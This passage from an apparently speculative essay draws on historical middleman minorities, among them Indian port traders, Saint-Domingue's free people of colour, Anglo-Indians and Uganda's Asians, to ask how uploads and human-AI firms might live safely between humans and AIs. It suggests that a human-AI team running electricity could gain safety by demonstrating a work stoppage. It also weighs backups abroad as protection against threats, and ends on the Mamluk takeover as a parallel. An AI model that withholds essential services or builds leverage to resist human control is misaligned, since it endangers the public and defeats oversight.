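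Looting a merchant's warehouse would not give a mob his contacts in Arabia, and local Hindus could not set up a rival pilgrimage. Any Muslim could enter the trade by following the pilgrims, so merchants competed, and some of the profit went to local people through better prices. In 1528, a Muslim cleric on the Malabar coast found it remarkable that Hindu rulers treated Muslims so well when Muslims made up less than a tenth of the population.

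Jha compared riots in 248 towns. Between 1850 and 1950, towns that had been medieval ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as similar towns, although Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade about two centuries earlier. Between 1950 and 1995, the former ports were still about half as prone.

To test whether Muslim merchants had simply chosen towns that were already tolerant, Jha looked at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour, and found similar reductions in violence. Ports that had since silted up also stayed relatively peaceful. Modern ports showed no such effect, and neither did towns on medieval land routes, where Hindu traders could copy Muslim networks one short stage at a time. In inland towns where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons, a tradition of skilled crafts was associated with more violence.

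Jha attributes the lasting peace to habits and organisations that continued after the trade ended. The religious leaders of the Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long history in the port of Surat, influence which trades members enter. Bohras often go into businesses that Hindus traditionally avoided, and they pay for clinics that also treat non-Bohras.

Peace can end when a group's skills stop being rare. Jha suggests that this contributed to the expulsion of the Jews from Spain in 1492. Many Jews had converted to Christianity, some by force, and Spanish rulers could employ the converts as administrators. Because the converts had the same training, the rulers no longer needed those who had remained Jewish.

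*Trading for peace* (Jha, 2018) presents a theoretical model of the threats vulnerable people can make. In the model, outsiders who supply something valuable are safer if they can credibly threaten to leave. People who cannot leave are safer if they can hold back effort in ways an overseer cannot detect. Jha's example is the indigenous people of colonial Mexico who produced cochineal, a red dye made from insects. Their knowledge and care were hard to extract by force, which helped them survive colonial rule and even prosper.

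### The free people of colour in Saint-Domingue

Merchants with contacts abroad can sometimes leave, but the richer free people of colour in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, owned plantations, which they could not take with them if they left.

The law classed every free person with any African ancestry as a free person of colour. Some colonists thought a single African ancestor thirteen generations back, or one part in 8,192, was enough. Régent's *Des colonies à l’Europe* (2023) reports 24,848 free people of colour, 30,831 whites and 434,424 slaves in 1789.

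Wealth brought the free people of colour in Saint-Domingue closer to the whites. *The Free Men of Colour and the Revolution in Saint Domingue, 1789-1792* (Stein, 1981) describes how planters among them owned slaves and sent their children to school in France, and how free men of colour hunted runaways. A law of 1685 had promised freed people the same rights as those born free, but after 1763, as free people of colour grew in number and wealth, whites took many of these rights away. Men of colour still had to do military or police service but could no longer become officers. Poor whites, who competed with them for jobs and were often less successful, hated them most. In the racial theory of the time, the two "species" of men in the colony had produced a third, "hybrid" one.

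In March 1790 the French National Assembly gave the vote to free property owners aged 25 or over. White colonists refused to apply the decree to people of colour, according to the City of Paris' *Free People of Color get Involved in the Revolution*. Vincent Ogé, a rich merchant of one-quarter African descent, returned from Paris that October and led an armed revolt to demand the vote, but he was not trying to free the slaves. The authorities crushed the revolt and executed Ogé and a fellow leader, Jean-Baptiste Chavanne, on the wheel in February 1791, according to Brown University's *The French Revolution and the Free People of Color*.

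Six months later the slaves of the northern plain revolted, and the whites needed allies. In the west, free men of colour had armed a few hundred slaves to fight beside them against white militias. When the free men made peace with the whites that autumn, they agreed to have these slaves deported, and many of the slaves died. On 4 April 1792 France granted full citizenship to all free people of colour, largely in the hope that they would help put down the slave revolt.

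After that they were no longer united. French officials in the colony began freeing slaves in 1793, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies on 4 February 1794. This helped win the rebels over to France against Britain and Spain, according to CHNM's *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794*. Some planters of colour joined the British, who would let them keep their slaves. Others fought for France under André Rigaud, who came to control the south.

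In the War of Knives (1799–1800), Rigaud fought Toussaint Louverture, who held the north, mainly for control of the colony, and lost. Former slaves filled both armies and some mixed-race officers served Louverture, although people often describe the war as one between mixed-race and black Haitians. Louverture had been born a slave but was free well before the revolution, so under the old law he too had been a free man of colour.

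Rigaud and his ally Alexandre Pétion returned in 1802 with an army Napoleon had sent against Louverture. When it became clear that France meant to restore slavery and the old racial order, Pétion changed sides and joined Louverture's former generals, who won independence for Haiti in 1804.

Property first tied the free people of colour to the whites, but a law based on ancestry then drove them into revolt. They were most united while that law was in force, and after it ended they divided by what they owned, where they lived and which commander they served. This supports the concern that a law classing uploads as software could give uploads and AIs a shared grievance, but it also suggests that repealing the law could end their alliance.

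### The Anglo-Indians

Some British people in India saw the French colony of Saint-Domingue as a warning. Viscount Valentia, who visited Bengal in 1803, wrote that people of mixed descent had ruined every country that let them rise, and gave Saint-Domingue as an example.

The people he feared, now known as Anglo-Indians, descended mostly from British men and Indian women. In the 1680s the East India Company, then a trading company with a few coastal forts, had encouraged its soldiers in Madras to marry local women. A century later it ruled large territories and had plenty of applicants from Britain. Between 1786 and 1795 it excluded Anglo-Indians from most of its civil and military posts. They could still join the army as drummers, but not as officers.

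Most Anglo-Indians did not turn against the British for excluding them, partly because others treated them as British. James Skinner, the son of a Scottish officer and an Indian woman, served in the army of the Marathas, an Indian power. When war with the British approached in 1803, his commander dismissed him and the other officers of British descent. Skinner then raised a cavalry regiment for the East India Company. During the uprising of 1857, rebels killed Anglo-Indians along with Europeans, and most of the community backed the British.

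The British rewarded them with jobs on the railways, in the telegraph service and in customs, where a loyal workforce was valuable. By the twentieth century, much of the community depended on the government for work. The government defined their legal status to suit its own needs. In the 1920s, it counted them as Indians when they applied for official posts and as Europeans when it needed men for local defence.

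Britain left India in 1947 without securing lasting protection for Anglo-Indians. But the Indian constitution reserved a shrinking number of government jobs for them for ten years and let the president nominate up to two of them to the lower house of parliament. Many emigrated to Britain, Australia or Canada.

Their ancestry and jobs decided which side they were on. But they suffered no general massacre or expulsion when that side withdrew. One likely reason is that they had no great wealth to seize and few people owed them money.

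### The expulsion of Uganda's Asians

Uganda's Asians had wealth to seize. Most were descendants of traders and workers who came from India under British rule. Colonial policy largely kept them out of farming, so they ran shops and cotton-processing plants while Africans grew the cotton and British officials governed. By the late 1960s there were about 75,000 of them, under 1% of the population, and they dominated the country's trade.

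Many had kept British passports, but in 1968 Britain restricted entry even for its own passport holders unless a parent or grandparent had ties to the country. This made it harder for them to leave in an orderly way.

In August 1972 General Idi Amin, who had seized power the year before, gave Asians who were not Ugandan citizens 90 days to leave. Officials also rejected the citizenship papers of thousands who thought they were safe, often on technicalities. Most of the community left, about 28,000 of them for Britain. The regime handed out their businesses and homes, many of them to soldiers and supporters. Many of the new owners had no suppliers or experience, and shops emptied. Trade and industry shrank badly in the following years.

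Jha argues that hostility arose in East Africa because Asian trading networks ran through family and community, so outsiders could not join and a small group kept most of the gains. Jha also warns that a ruler who takes protection money from a minority may allow occasional violence against it as a reminder to keep paying, and sees this pattern in Kenya under Daniel arap Moi and in Indonesia under Suharto.

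Jha contrasts this with the Ismailis, a Muslim community that avoids political bribery and shares its gains by funding local services. This may have earned them goodwill, but Amin expelled them too, even though many had taken Ugandan citizenship on the advice of their leader, the Aga Khan. Sharing gains with the public does not restrain an army that expects to profit from seizing a group's property.

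Soldiers drove Uganda's Asians out by force. They chose whom to expel by ancestry, and they wanted the Asians' property. The law did not stop them, and the Asians never had the chance to choose a side.

The skills of the Asians whom Amin expelled from Uganda proved hard to replace, but he either did not believe they would be or did not care. Rare skills protect a group only if potential attackers know how much they would lose. A human-AI team that runs an essential service such as electricity might therefore be safer if it had publicly shown what happens when it stops work.

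### Conditions for staying safely in between

These studies and cases suggest that groups in between can live in peace with both sides when most of the following hold:

1. Those who control armed force expect to gain more by dealing with the group than by robbing it.
2. What the group offers is hard to copy or seize.
3. Many people on both sides share the gains.
4. The group can leave or stop work, and others would miss it.
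5. The law does not single the group out.

The pogrom study supports the first condition, and evidence from the ports supports the second and third. The fourth comes mostly from Jha's model, and Uganda shows its limit, since a group's threat to leave has no force against a government that wants the group gone. The fifth relies mainly on a single case, Saint-Domingue.

| Hybrid | What others could copy or seize | What it could withhold |
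|---|---|---|
| Upload | Its file and the computer it runs on | Effort, unless someone runs a more obedient copy |
| Augmented person | The device, but not easily the person's skill with it | Labour, at the risk of losing maintenance |
| Human-AI firm | Its land, power stations and servers | Supplies, if its agents cooperate |

A human-AI firm could end up in much the same position as the moneylenders of the Pale. Suppose it sells electricity to households and lets them pay late when they lose work. In normal times this is profitable and makes the firm popular. Then AI eliminates many jobs in the same year that parliament debates whether such firms may own power stations. The firm no longer knows whether it will have customers next year, so it demands payment in advance. Families who had counted on paying late face a winter without heating, and a crowd gathers at the firm's gates.

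The transition to advanced AI could easily cause an economic shock and political uncertainty at the same time, the combination that preceded the pogroms. A government could reduce the danger by guaranteeing unpaid bills during a crisis, so that the firm would not need to demand immediate payment.

In Jha's model, the ability to leave protects a minority, but in Bonacich's theory, a minority that looks ready to leave attracts distrust. Hybrids would face the same dilemma. An upload that keeps a backup in another country is harder to threaten, but its neighbours may not trust it to run their power station. Owning property it couldn't move would reassure them, but they could seize that property.

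People can also create ties on purpose. Jha describes a project run by Vivek Garg in Manipur, in north-east India. Garg had placed separate craft orders with Naga women, who lived along the main highway, and Meitei women, who lived in the valley beyond it. Extortion on the road and a 121-day blockade then led eight of the fourteen Meitei women to default on their loans from the project. Garg then offered the Naga women an order that was too large to fill alone and required Meitei designs. The two groups worked together, raised their margins by 37% and later shared other orders. This is one small success, but a city could similarly offer contracts that humans, uploads and AIs could fulfil only by working together.

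### Where the comparison fails

Thieves could not steal a trader's contacts, because these existed only in the trust between people. An upload's skills, memories and knowledge of whom to call are all in its file, so a thief who copied the file would get most of what made the upload valuable, though old partners might refuse to deal with the copy if they found out. The port merchants' best protection would therefore be much weaker for uploads.

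AIs could also learn to do what hybrids do. Rulers in Spain had enough Christian administrators only after generations of conversions, but an AI company could record how a human-AI firm settles disputes between people and machines, train a model on the records and offer the same service within months. Hybrids would keep an advantage mainly where their identity matters, as when a family trusts an upload because it remembers their mother.

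A struggle over advanced AI might also last only a few years, whereas Muslims and Hindus in the ports had nearly a thousand years of trade in which to develop habits that survived the trade's decline. Fast uploads might feel that they had centuries to develop such habits, but the humans they needed to get along with would experience only a few years.

Most of the groups in these cases were also weaker than the people who threatened them. Hybrids might be stronger than unaugmented humans, and perhaps than some AIs. Medieval Egypt is a closer parallel. Its sultans bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as elite soldiers, called Mamluks, who stood between the ruler and the population. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. They kept recruiting mainly by buying boys from abroad, so ordinary Egyptians remained outside the ruling group.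 Powerful hybrids might likewise not need to choose between humans and AIs, and unaugmented humans could still end up with no say.
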